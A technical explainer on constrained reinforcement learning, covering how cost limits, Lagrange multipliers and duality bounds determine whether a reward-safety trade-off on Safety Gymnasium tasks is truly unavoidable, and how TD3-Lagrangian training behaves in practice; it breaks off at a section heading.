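# The performance-safety trade-off in constrained reinforcement learning: testing whether a task makes it unavoidable

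## Reward, cost and the constrained learning problem

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to do a task well while keeping a measure of harm below a set limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, acts by trial and error in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training changes the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, which records unsafe events such as collisions. Researchers intend it for robots, self-driving cars and power grids, where an agent trained only to maximise reward could hurt people or break equipment, though most experiments run in simulation.

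Safe behaviour often earns less reward than reckless behaviour. The task may make the lower reward unavoidable, or training may have failed to find behaviour that is both safe and successful. Telling these cases apart requires some vocabulary and a little mathematics, and a single example task is enough to introduce most of it.

### A robot, its goals and its hazards

PointGoal is a task in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. A small robot drives around a flat floor to reach a goal. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the robot as having two controls, one that pushes it forward or back and one that turns it. The robot senses its own motion through a few instruments and detects the goal and nearby obstacles with a simulated lidar. When it enters the goal circle, the goal moves to a new random place and the rest of the layout stays the same.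 Hazards, which are areas the robot can drive through but should not, are scattered over the floor.

The agent's policy, π, is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions, and is usually a neural network. An episode is one run of the task, which here lasts 1,000 steps and starts from a new random layout. The return, J_r(π), is the average total reward the policy collects per episode, taken over the layouts and any randomness in the policy.

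The reward has two parts. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page gives the first as

r_t = (D_last − D_now) β

where D_last and D_now are the distances to the goal one step ago and now, and β is a scaling constant. The second is a bonus for each goal reached. Between one goal and the next the distance terms telescope: whatever route the robot takes, they add up to β times the distance by which it has closed in. A detour around a hazard therefore loses no reward directly. It loses time, and in an episode of fixed length lost time means fewer goals.

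Driving into a hazard adds to the cost. J_c(π) is the expected total cost over an episode, and the cost limit, d, is the largest acceptable value of J_c(π). In the older Safety Gym suite, from which Safety Gymnasium descends, the cost at each step was by default either 0 or 1. Ji and colleagues think this loses information, since a robot that nudges a vase receives the same cost as one that sends it flying.

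### The constrained problem

With these pieces the learning problem fits on one line:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A policy that meets the limit is feasible, whatever its return. In PointGoal, a policy that never moves the robot is feasible if the robot starts clear of the hazards, even though it never reaches the goal.

The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so the constraint doesn't distinguish between a policy that incurs about 25 in every episode and one that incurs 250 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the rest. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, mentions stricter constraints that cap the probability that an episode's cost passes some threshold, or the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes. Benchmarks mostly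 constrain only the expected cost.

Discounting also affects how strict a cost limit is. Theoretical work often multiplies the reward and cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that later events count for less. Ji and colleagues define return and cost this way and train with γ = 0.99, but they report plain episode totals in their results tables. If an agent incurs a cost of 1 at each of 1,000 steps, its plain total is 1,000 and its discounted total is just under 100, so a limit of 25 is much stricter when it applies to the plain total.

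### Why cost is separate from reward

Instead of using a constraint, a designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe event and train as usual. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can know in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. With a constraint, the designer can at least specify the limit in the same units people will use to check it.

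Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), following Ray and colleagues, note in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safety requirements also tend to saturate. Once a system meets its threshold, lowering the cost further does not make it safer in the relevant sense. Under a fixed penalty, however, the system continues to give up reward to reduce cost below the threshold.

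One objection to constraints is that someone still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there produces an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward would, so the constraint may only move the difficulty. Ray and colleagues answer that people can learn cost functions from human data, as they do reward functions, and conjecture that a rule such as not striking a human will transfer between tasks better than a reward function does. This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the problem, because J_c still measures only what the designer chose to count. At the first hazardous level of PointGoal, for example, the robot can ram a vase without increasing J_c, because only the hazards count towards cost.

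### The Lagrangian

Most methods handle the constraint by folding it back into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost. If λ is fixed, this is a penalty like the one in the previous paragraphs. But the algorithm can also adjust λ during training, raising it while the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

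Some published results show the effect of λ's size. Ji and colleagues trained PPO, a common algorithm that ignores cost, and TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to TRPO, another common algorithm, on the first hazardous level of PointGoal. The table compares their results with those of a robot that stands still and gives the Lagrangian of each for a cost limit of 25.

| Policy | Return | Cost | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 0.5 | L at λ = 1 |
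|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.32 | 48.20 | 24.0 | 14.7 | 3.1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.99 | 22.87 | 19.2 | 20.1 | 21.1 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 |

At λ = 0.1 the reckless policy scores best, although its cost is nearly twice the limit. At λ = 0.5 the feasible and fairly successful policy scores best, and at λ = 1 the policy that does nothing does. For these three policies, the useful range of λ is about 0.29 to 0.83, which a designer would not know before training. Spoor and colleagues describe the same general pattern, in which a multiplier that is too low gives policies that violate the limit and one that is too high gives overcautious policies with poor returns. They add that adjusting the multiplier automatically is standard practice but does not guarantee that the final cost will stay within the limit.

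The algorithms differ in how they use experience. An on-policy method, such as PPO or TRPO, learns only from steps that its current policy has just taken, and discards them after the update. An off-policy method stores past steps, including those of earlier policies, and learns from them repeatedly. TD3-Lagrangian, which is often used as a high-reward baseline, is off-policy and has critics for both reward and cost. A critic is a network that estimates how much reward or cost will follow if the agent keeps to its policy from a given situation.

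### The benchmark tasks and the limit of 25

PointGoal is one of a family. Safety Gymnasium combines several robots, from the simple Point and a two-wheeled Car to four-legged machines, with a handful of tasks:

| Task | What earns reward | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Approaching and reaching a series of goals | Hazards and fragile vases |
| Button | Pressing whichever button is lit | Moving objects, called gremlins, among others |
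| Push | Moving a box to a series of goals | Hazards and pillars |
| Circle | Moving fast along a circle | Walls that cut off part of the circle |
| Velocity | Moving fast | A speed limit |

The first four tasks come in levels 0 to 2. An environment's name gives its robot, task and level, so CarGoal2 is the Car robot on the hardest Goal level. Level 0 of Goal has no hazards and no cost, and Safety-Gymnasium lists none for level 0 of Push either. Level 1 of Goal has eight hazards and one vase that incurs no cost. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and the robot now incurs a cost both for touching a vase and for setting one in motion. The floor also gets larger at each level, so crowding increases more slowly than the number of objects.

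These tasks set reward against cost in different ways. In Velocity, the conflict follows from the definitions, since reward rises with speed and every step above the speed limit incurs a cost of 1. Ji and colleagues report that on the Velocity tasks PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to PPO, cut cost by 98 per cent and reward by 45 per cent relative to PPO. At least part of that loss of reward was unavoidable. In Circle, the walls cut across the most rewarding path, so the best safe route has to leave the circle and run straight for part of the way. In Goal, the formulas don't fix the size of any loss, which depends on where the hazards lie and how quickly a good policy could get around them.

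The customary cost limit is 25 per episode. If the cost at each step is 0 or 1, this permits an unsafe event at 25 of 1,000 steps, or 2.5 per cent. Ji and colleagues used this limit for every task, but it is more restrictive in some than in others. Unconstrained PPO incurred a cost of 48.20 on PointGoal1 and 943.57 on the Velocity task with the four-legged Ant, so meeting the limit requires a cut of about half in the first case and 97 per cent in the second. Spoor and colleagues complain that people often set the limit arbitrarily, without considering how restrictive it is for the task.

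Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, go further and reject positive limits for safety-critical work. They argue that if a unit of cost stands for a catastrophe, no positive amount is acceptable and d should be 0. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero also means that unsafe events almost surely never happen, which avoids the problem with limiting only an average. Their argument is convincing for collisions with people but weaker where cost stands for wear or resource use, and they accept positive limits there.

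### Safety after training and safety during it

A policy that is safe at the end of training may have entered thousands of hazards during training. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend three measurements: the final policy's return, its cost, and the average cost over all of training. The third matters when learning happens in the real world. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the suite, gives the example of a self-driving car, which should learn to avoid accidents without having any. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator, where mistakes do no damage, and evaluate only the final policy.

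The final policy is what matters when testing whether a task forces a trade-off, because accidents during training don't change which policies exist. A method that must stay safe throughout training explores less and may find a policy with a lower return, but that would be a limit of the method.

### Task or method?

On CarGoal2, Ji and colleagues found that PPO reached a return of 31.59 at a cost of 215.74. PPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost to 16.81, well under the limit, with a return of 0.59. Its policy is feasible but achieves almost nothing. This could mean that training got stuck, or that the task's ten hazards and ten vases leave no room for a policy that is both quick and safe. PPO's result could be cited as evidence for the second explanation, since its high return came with a high cost.

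An apparent trade-off between reward and safety sometimes comes from the algorithm rather than the task. On RacecarGoal1, Ji and colleagues found that PPO earned a reward of 11.29 at a cost of 106.40, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 2.90 at a cost of 12.70. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 13.40 at a cost of 19.20, which is more reward than unconstrained PPO and within the cost limit. Without this third result, the task would have seemed to force a choice between reward and safety.

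It is harder to tell whether safety and success exclude each other in PointGoal at level 2. Wagner and colleagues trained a range of constrained methods on this task with the cost limit set to 0. CPO, which tries to keep every update within the limit, ended with a return of −1.5 at a cost of 9.3, and the related method C-TRPO ended with −2.5 at 8.7. A third method, CUP, reached a return of 7.2, but at a cost of 110. The negative returns mean that the robot on balance moved away from its goals under CPO and C-TRPO. A robot that stood still, clear of the obstacles, would have scored 0 on both return and cost, so these two methods clearly fell short of what the task allows. Wagner and colleagues' own method, SB-TRPO, did better, with a return of 2.4 at a cost of 18. It remains unknown from these results whether any policy could reach CUP's return of 7.2 at a cost of 18.

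## What it means for a trade-off to be unavoidable

The claim that no policy on this task is both high-reward and low-cost is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify how much reward, how little cost or which policies. The PointGoal2 question of whether any policy reaches a return of 7.2 at a cost of 18 has a yes-or-no answer because it specifies both numbers.

### Stating the claim

To make the claim precise, choose a return target r, a cost limit d and a class of policies Π. The true frontier for that class is

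R(d) = the highest J_r(π) among policies π in Π with J_c(π) ≤ d.

The trade-off is unavoidable for this target, limit and class if R(d) < r.

A single policy in the class with a return of at least r and a cost of at most d refutes the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable at those levels. No number of failed training runs can prove the claim, because it also covers policies that nobody has trained. Raising the cost limit d only admits more policies, so the best achievable return, R(d), never falls as d rises. If a return of 8 is impossible at a cost limit of 1, it is also impossible at 0.5, but it may be possible at 2. Showing that a return is impossible at a limit of zero therefore doesn't show that it is impossible at the customary limit of 25.

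Whether a trade-off is unavoidable depends as much on the performance target as on the safety limit. Researchers may base the target on the intended use, such as the number of goals a delivery robot has to reach, or on the return of an unconstrained baseline. If they use a baseline's return, the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable can be true but uninformative. In the Velocity tasks, for example, no safe policy can match the return of the fastest policy, but that doesn't explain why a safe method would get only half the return that a safe policy could.

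A very small task shows how the definition works. A robot comes to a fork and picks one of two routes. The short route gives a return of 10 and a cost of 5, and the long route gives a return of 4 and a cost of 0. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, then

J_r = 4 + 6p and J_c = 5p.

With a cost limit d of up to 5, p can be at most d/5. The frontier is therefore R(d) = 4 + 1.2d up to d = 5, and 10 for higher limits. At a limit of 1, the best policy takes the short route one time in five and earns 5.2. Reaching a target of 8 requires a limit of at least about 3.3.

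### Which policies count

Three classes of policy are relevant, and the same task can have a different frontier for each.

**Full-state policies** may use the full current state of the environment and its history, and may randomise, so a claim about this class is a claim about the task itself. In the discounted setting, memory doesn't improve the return and cost they can achieve. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, proves that in tasks with finitely many states and actions, any policy that uses the past has the same discounted return and cost as some randomised policy that depends only on the current state. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) gives the corresponding result for a wide range of continuous tasks. For undiscounted totals over a 1,000-step episode, the state has to include the step number, since the best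 action may depend on how much time is left.

**Observation-limited policies** use only what the agent senses. Suppose a hazard lies behind a wall, on the left or the right with equal probability, and the robot can't see it until it has chosen a side. A policy with access to the full state always picks the clear side, but one that relies on the robot's sensors picks the wrong side half the time. A combination of return and cost that is possible with full information may therefore be impossible for any controller the robot could run.

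Memory helps in this class, because a robot that remembers where it passed a hazard can avoid it later. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) bounds what an agent loses by keeping only a limited history. The loss in the best return shrinks to zero as the history gets longer, provided the constraint leaves enough slack. The loss may be large for a network that reacts only to its current observation.

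**Reachable policies** are those that a given network, algorithm and training budget can produce. The network's form rules out some policies. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that most networks in the literature output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a network has trouble representing "steer left or right of the hazard with equal probability", because the mean of those two actions is driving straight into it. The training budget rules out more policies, so a claim about reachable policies is largely about the method.

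Each class contains the next, so at any limit

R_reachable(d) ≤ R_observation(d) ≤ R_full(d).

If a target is impossible for full-state policies, it is also impossible for the other two classes. A trained network that meets both the target and the limit refutes the claim of impossibility for all three. But when five algorithms fail, their failure is some evidence about what those algorithms can reach and much weaker evidence about the task. Authors seldom make this distinction. For example, Spoor and colleagues define the constrained problem over policies with a given set of network parameters, so strictly speaking their frontier is for a network class.

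### When no policy meets the limit

If J_c*, the lowest cost that any policy in the class can attain, exceeds the limit d, the problem is infeasible and no policy meets the limit, whatever its return. For example, a robot might start every episode inside a hazard and need at least 30 steps to drive out. If each step in the hazard adds 1 to the cost, the total is at least 30, so no policy can meet a limit of 25.

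In this case, no policy reaches r within d, but calling this a trade-off would be misleading because giving up return doesn't make the robot any safer. The designer has to change the limit or the starting conditions. The opposite case is a target that no policy reaches even without the limit, such as a return of 12 in the fork. A real trade-off requires that some policy meets the limit, some policy meets the target, and no policy does both. An unsafe baseline with a high return can show that the second condition holds.

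Feasibility is often easy to prove, because one feasible policy is enough, such as standing still in PointGoal. Proving infeasibility requires minimising cost alone, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the cost as a negative reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that, for a finite task with a single constraint, this can be done in polynomial time. The lowest cost a training run reaches isn't enough to prove infeasibility, because the minimum, J_c*, may be lower.

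A Lagrange multiplier that keeps growing is an unreliable sign that no policy can stay within the limit. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), which uses a separate multiplier for each state, shows that the multiplier goes to infinity at states from which every policy exceeds the limit. But a multiplier also keeps growing when feasible policies exist and training fails to find them.

A result from Wagner and colleagues also covers infeasible limits. In finite tasks, an idealised version of their SB-TRPO update converges to the lowest achievable cost, J_c*, whether or not that is zero. If each update requires less than the largest available cost reduction, it also converges to the best return among policies with that cost, which is the left end of the frontier. The version they run on robots approximates this update and has only local guarantees.

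### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

In the fork, return and cost are linear functions of p. This is no longer true when the agent makes many decisions in a row, because changing what it does in one state changes how often it visits later states. The standard solution is to describe a policy by where the agent spends its time.

For a finite task with discount factor γ, the occupancy measure of a policy is

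ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(S_t = s, A_t = a),

where S_t and A_t are the state and action at step t. It is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Return and cost are then weighted sums:

J_r = Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ) and J_c = Σ ν(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Both are linear in ν. Not every set of non-negative numbers is a possible ν, since an agent can't spend time in a state without getting there. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′, then for every state s

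Σ_a ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ν(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′).

The left side is the time spent in s, and the right side is the starts in s plus the arrivals from elsewhere. Conversely, any non-negative ν that satisfies these equations belongs to some policy, which takes action a in state s with probability ν(s, a) / Σ_b ν(s, b).

The constrained problem is now to choose ν ≥ 0 to maximise one linear function, subject to the flow equations and the single inequality J_c ≤ d. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. The maximum is R(d) for full-state policies, so we can find it without training and be certain that no full-state policy within the cost limit does better. Altman's work is the usual reference for this approach. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives the version for episodes of fixed length, which drops the discounting and uses a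 separate set of probabilities for each step. The fork has only one decision, so its programme has two variables, the probabilities of the two routes.

The programme needs the transition probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair. Dividing 20 continuous quantities into ten levels each would give 10^20 states, so the method can determine whether the trade-off is unavoidable in small grid worlds but is infeasible for PointGoal. We can still learn something from it about the shape of the frontier in larger tasks.

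### Why the frontier is concave

Take any two policies, A and B, and toss a weighted coin before each episode. With probability w the agent follows A for the whole episode, and otherwise B. Its expected return is w J_r(A) + (1 − w) J_r(B), and its expected cost is the same mixture of the two costs. On a plot of return against cost, the mixture lies on the straight line between A and B. The frontier can't dip below a line between two of its own points, so it is concave:

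R(w d₁ + (1 − w) d₂) ≥ w R(d₁) + (1 − w) R(d₂).

The linear programme leads to the same conclusion. Averaging two occupancy measures that satisfy the flow equations gives a third that also satisfies them, so some policy achieves the mixture by randomising its actions in each state, without flipping a coin at the start to choose between two policies. Paternain and colleagues use this argument for continuous states and actions.

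Concavity means that each further unit of permitted cost adds at most as much return as the one before. In the fork, each unit adds 1.2 up to a cost of 5 and nothing after that.

We can also combine published results, such as those of Ji and colleagues for PPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1. An agent that ran PPO's policy in about 8.4 per cent of episodes and TRPO-Lagrangian's in the rest would have an average cost of 25 and a return of about 19.6. Apart from measurement error, the true frontier at a cost limit of 25 therefore has a return of at least that much.

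Few engineers would want to ship that agent, since it would run the reckless policy in about one episode in twelve. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises a related objection, that randomised behaviour is hard to explain and to hold anyone accountable for. But excluding randomness changes the frontier. If the robot at the fork must always take the same route, R(d) stays at 4 until the limit reaches 5 and then jumps to 10, so it isn't concave. The computation also gets harder. The same post proves that even deciding whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

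An optimal policy usually needs very little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With a single cost limit, that policy randomizes between two actions in at most one state. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) shows that no randomness is needed in tasks where no single state has positive probability. Safety Gymnasium's random layouts may have much the same effect, since a deterministic policy could take the short route on some layouts and the long route on others.

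### A certificate of impossibility

For a task too large for the linear programme, there is a way to prove that a target is out of reach without computing R(d). It uses the Lagrangian, and it takes three lines. Pick any λ ≥ 0 and let π be any feasible policy. Because J_c(π) ≤ d, the term λ(d − J_c(π)) is zero or positive, and so

J_r(π) ≤ J_r(π) + λ(d − J_c(π))
= [J_r(π) − λJ_c(π)] + λd
≤ max over π′ of [J_r(π′) − λJ_c(π′)] + λd.

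We call the last line U(λ). No feasible policy earns more than U(λ), so if U(λ) < r for even one λ, the target r is impossible at the limit d. The argument doesn't need concavity, randomisation or a finite number of states. It holds for any class of policies, as long as the maximum is taken over that whole class.

In the fork, the short route scores 10 − 5λ on the combined objective and the long route scores 4. A mixture of the two scores in between, so the maximum is the larger of the two scores. For a cost limit of 1, the bounds are as follows.

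| λ | Short route, 10 − 5λ | Long route | Maximum | U(λ) at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

At λ = 1.2 the bound is 5.2, which equals R(1), so a target of 8 is impossible. Any λ between 0.5 and 4 rules out 8. A target only slightly above the frontier requires a much more precise choice of λ. Ruling out 5.3, for example, requires a λ between 1.175 and 1.3.

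The argument requires the exact maximum or a number that is certainly no smaller. Training guarantees neither, because a trained policy is only one of the candidates in the maximum and its score may fall below it. Suppose an agent trained on the fork with λ = 1 finds only the long route. Its score is 4, and adding λd = 1 gives an apparent bound of 5, but the true bound is 6. The apparent bound would rule out a target of 5.1, which the robot can meet by taking the short route one time in five. Poor training thus lowers the apparent bound and makes the "certificate" look stronger than it is.

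Paternain and colleagues allow for this error by assuming that the learning algorithm gets within some δ of the true maximum. Adding δ to the trained policy's score would give a valid bound, but nobody knows δ for a deep network on a robot task.

In a finite task there is a sound way to bound the maximum from above. Find a function V on the states such that, for every state s and action a,

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

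Applying the inequality at each step shows that no policy starting from s can collect more than V(s) in combined reward. The average of V over the starting states is therefore at least as large as the maximum combined reward. This holds even if V is a crude overestimate, as long as it satisfies the inequality in every state. These inequalities, with λ as a further variable, make up the dual of the linear programme. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* shows that the two programmes have the same optimal value under suitable conditions. A trained critic looks similar to V, but training doesn't make it satisfy the inequality in every state.

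Many algorithms also add an entropy bonus, which rewards random behaviour to encourage exploration. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) takes the same bounding step with the bonus included. When the agent has finitely many actions, the bonus is never negative, so the maximum of return plus bonus is still a valid bound on return, though a looser one.

### Why the right multiplier can give the wrong policy

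At λ = 1.2 both routes through the fork score 4, and so does every mixture of them, since 4 + 6p − 1.2 × 5p = 4 for any p. The multiplier that gives the best possible bound therefore doesn't determine which policy the robot should follow. An algorithm that maximises the combined objective at λ = 1.2 may choose the short route, whose cost is five times the limit, or the long route, which earns 1.2 less than the limit allows. Just below 1.2 the short route scores highest, and just above it the long route does, so no fixed multiplier singles out the policy that earns 5.2.

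Fixing λ at its optimal value gives the right optimal value for the original problem but not necessarily the right policy, although Spoor and colleagues, like much of the literature, write that it is equivalent to solving that problem. As *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues, a combined reward with fixed weights always has a deterministic policy among its best. In tasks like the fork, no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem, so maximising the combined reward is not enough to solve it.

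*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more practical example. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as it can in the area between them. From the middle area it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or go back. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin toss at every step solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose the three goals are instead combined into a single weighted reward. If the weights are equal, all policies score the same because every step earns the same reward. Unequal weights give the robot an incentive to neglect one of the places.

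To solve this, they train a policy that takes the current multipliers as an input, and they keep adjusting the multipliers after training, while the robot works. They prove that the resulting behaviour meets the requirements in the long run and comes within a small margin of the best return, even though no single setting of the multipliers would achieve this. In the fork, such a robot would take the long route until its average cost fell below the limit, take the short route once, and then repeat the cycle.

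If training with a fixed multiplier yields one policy that violates the safety constraint and another that satisfies it but has a low return, this doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. A policy that satisfies the constraint with a higher return may still exist.

### When the best certificate is exact

U(λ) is an upper bound for every λ, but it isn't obvious that any λ brings it down to R(d). If none does, some true claims of impossibility have no certificate of this kind. The difference between the lowest U(λ) and R(d) is the duality gap, and Paternain and colleagues prove that it is zero under four conditions:

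- the reward and cost at each step are bounded;
- some policy has a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition);
- return and cost are discounted totals;
- the class contains every randomised policy that sees the full state.

The proof uses the frontier's concavity. At each point inside its range, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else. The slope of the line that touches the frontier at d is the λ that makes U(λ) equal to R(d). In the fork, the line at d = 1 has slope 1.2. Under these conditions, every true claim that R(d) < r can therefore be proved with some multiplier, provided the maximisation can be carried out.

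If only deterministic policies are allowed, the frontier of the fork is a step, and no straight line can touch it at d = 1 without falling below it at d = 5. The best deterministic policy within the limit earns 4, so a target of 5 is impossible. But the lowest bound any multiplier gives is still 5.2, which is too high to rule that target out.

Slater's condition fails for the zero limit that Wagner and colleagues favour, because no policy can have a cost below zero. This causes no problem in the fork, where any λ of at least 1.2 gives the correct bound of 4 at d = 0. In other tasks, the frontier may rise infinitely steeply at zero. If R(d) behaved like √d there, the bound at d = 0 would be 1/(4λ), which approaches the true value of 0 only as λ grows without limit. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) shows that, for rewards between 0 and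 1, the best multiplier is at most 1/((1 − γ)c), where c is the slack that some policy leaves below the limit, so less slack may require a larger multiplier.

Using networks as policies is a more serious departure from the theorem. The same paper notes that the gap is generally not zero for policies with a fixed set of parameters, but Paternain and colleagues show that it is small if the network can imitate any policy closely. If the network's action probabilities can always come within a total difference of ε from those of any policy, the best bound computed over networks falls below the full-state optimum by at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, ε/(1 − γ) is 100ε, and the constant grows with the Lagrange multiplier. Because this bound can fall below the full-state optimum, even an exact maximum over networks doesn't certify a limit on what the task allows until one adds this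 error back.

The theorem's conclusion can hold even when a policy doesn't observe the full state. The proof uses the full state only to guarantee that a mixture of two policies is itself in the policy class. An agent with memory can randomly choose one of the two policies at the start of an episode and remember the choice, so its frontier is also concave. An agent without memory can't do this, so its frontier may not be concave.

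The result also assumes that the task's dynamics are fixed. A designer may instead want a policy that performs well and stays safe under the worst of several possible dynamics, for example because the simulator is inaccurate. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where this requirement creates a gap, which disappears when the uncertainty is removed.

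Paternain and colleagues tested their theory on a grid world much like the fork. The agent has to cross by one of two bridges. The short path uses an unsafe bridge, which the constraint requires the agent to avoid with 99 per cent probability, and the safe path is a long detour. When they maximised the combined objective exactly, with a shortest-path algorithm, the gap effectively vanished. When they replaced the exact maximum with a single step of policy-gradient learning, the gap shrank more slowly, and their theory guarantees only that it will end up near zero. They also grouped neighbouring squares and forced the policy to treat all the squares in a group alike. The gap grew as the groups got coarser, even though the grid hadn't changed, and with the coarsest groups the agent couldn't learn a successful policy at all.

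A zero duality gap means that the best bound equals R(d). R(d) may be low, so a zero gap doesn't show that a safe policy can earn a high return. The fork, for example, has no gap, but a return of 8 at a cost of 1 is impossible there.

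## Training TD3-Lagrangian as the high-reward, high-cost baseline

Researchers often train TD3-Lagrangian to get an unsafe policy that shows a return target is achievable, although the algorithm, like other constrained methods, is designed to keep cost within a limit. It produces a high-reward, high-cost policy only when it fails to do this, and whether it fails depends on the task and on settings that are easy to get wrong.

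### One pass through the algorithm

TD3, short for Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, trains a policy network, called the actor, and several critics. For an action a taken after an observation s, a reward critic, Q_r(s, a), estimates the discounted future reward, and a cost critic, Q_c(s, a), estimates the discounted future cost. The steps below follow the code of OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms.

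During training, the algorithm adds random noise to the actor's chosen actions so that the robot also tries others. It stores each step's observation, action, reward, cost and next observation in a replay buffer. For each update, it draws a random batch of stored steps.

TD3 has two reward critics and trains both towards the same target,

y_r = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)),

where s′ is the next observation and a′ is the action the policy would take there. The critics and actor in this formula are slow-moving copies, called target networks, which keep the target from shifting with every update. The minimum corrects for a bias. Because the actor searches for actions with a high estimated reward, it tends to find those that a critic overrates. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, describe TD3 as a remedy for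 this overestimation in DDPG, its simpler predecessor.

OmniSafe also adds a little clipped noise to a′, which is called target smoothing. According to the documentation of DI-engine, another library, a deterministic policy can overfit to a narrow peak in the value estimate, and the noise reduces this by averaging the estimate over nearby actions. Finally, TD3 updates the actor less often than the critics, so that the value estimates can stabilize somewhat before the actor uses them.

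The Lagrangian version adds the cost critic, with the target

y_c = c + γ Q_c(s′, π(s′)).

OmniSafe uses a single cost critic and adds no noise to its target. TD3's main protection, taking the minimum of two critics, therefore applies only to reward. For cost, the dangerous error is underestimation rather than overestimation, because the actor is trained to favor actions with a low estimated cost and tends to find those whose cost the critic underestimates. Taking the maximum of two cost critics would protect against this, but the code doesn't do so.

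The actor then adjusts its actions to increase

(Q_r(s, π(s)) − λQ_c(s, π(s))) / (1 + λ).

The numerator is the combined objective from the Lagrangian. Dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change which action scores best, but it keeps the size of the update from growing with λ. At λ = 1 reward and cost each have a weight of 0.5, and at λ = 9 the weights are 0.1 and 0.9. The code uses only the first reward critic for Q_r, although a comment describes Q_r as the lower of the two.

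The last step adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η is the multiplier's step size. OmniSafe takes J_c from the logged costs of recent training episodes, so λ responds to costs that the robot actually incurred. The actor, by contrast, relies on the critic's estimate of discounted cost. At γ = 0.99, a steady rate of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 corresponds to a critic value of about 2.5.

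### Three multiplier updates

*Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation for SafePO, a similar library, gives example settings of d = 25, an initial λ of 0.001 and η = 0.035. Suppose the average episode cost is 60 at the first update, 40 at the second and 15 at the third.

| Update | Average cost | Excess over 25 | λ by the formula | λ with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.001 | 0.001 |
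| 1 | 60 | 35 | 1.226 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | 1.751 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | 1.401 | 0.086 |

The last column differs because SafePO passes the excess cost to Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent ones. Adam's first step is always η, whether the excess is 1 or 1,000. Adam also averages over earlier steps, so λ still rises at the third update even though the cost has fallen below the limit. OmniSafe lets the user choose the optimiser, so the same η can change λ by very different amounts in two experiments. For the three PointGoal1 policies compared earlier, the useful range of λ was about 0.29 to 0.83. The plain formula overshoots this range at the first update, and Adam takes at least nine updates to reach it.

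The frequency of updates matters just as much. SafePO updates the multiplier once per epoch, a fixed block of training steps. After a warm-up period, OmniSafe's TD3-Lagrangian updates it after every round of network updates. If there is a round after every step, Adam with η = 0.035 could raise λ by about 35 within one 1,000-step episode, before the robot completes another episode that would show the effect. Someone who copies a step size from SafePO to OmniSafe could easily make λ change much faster than intended.

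### How a run ends above the limit

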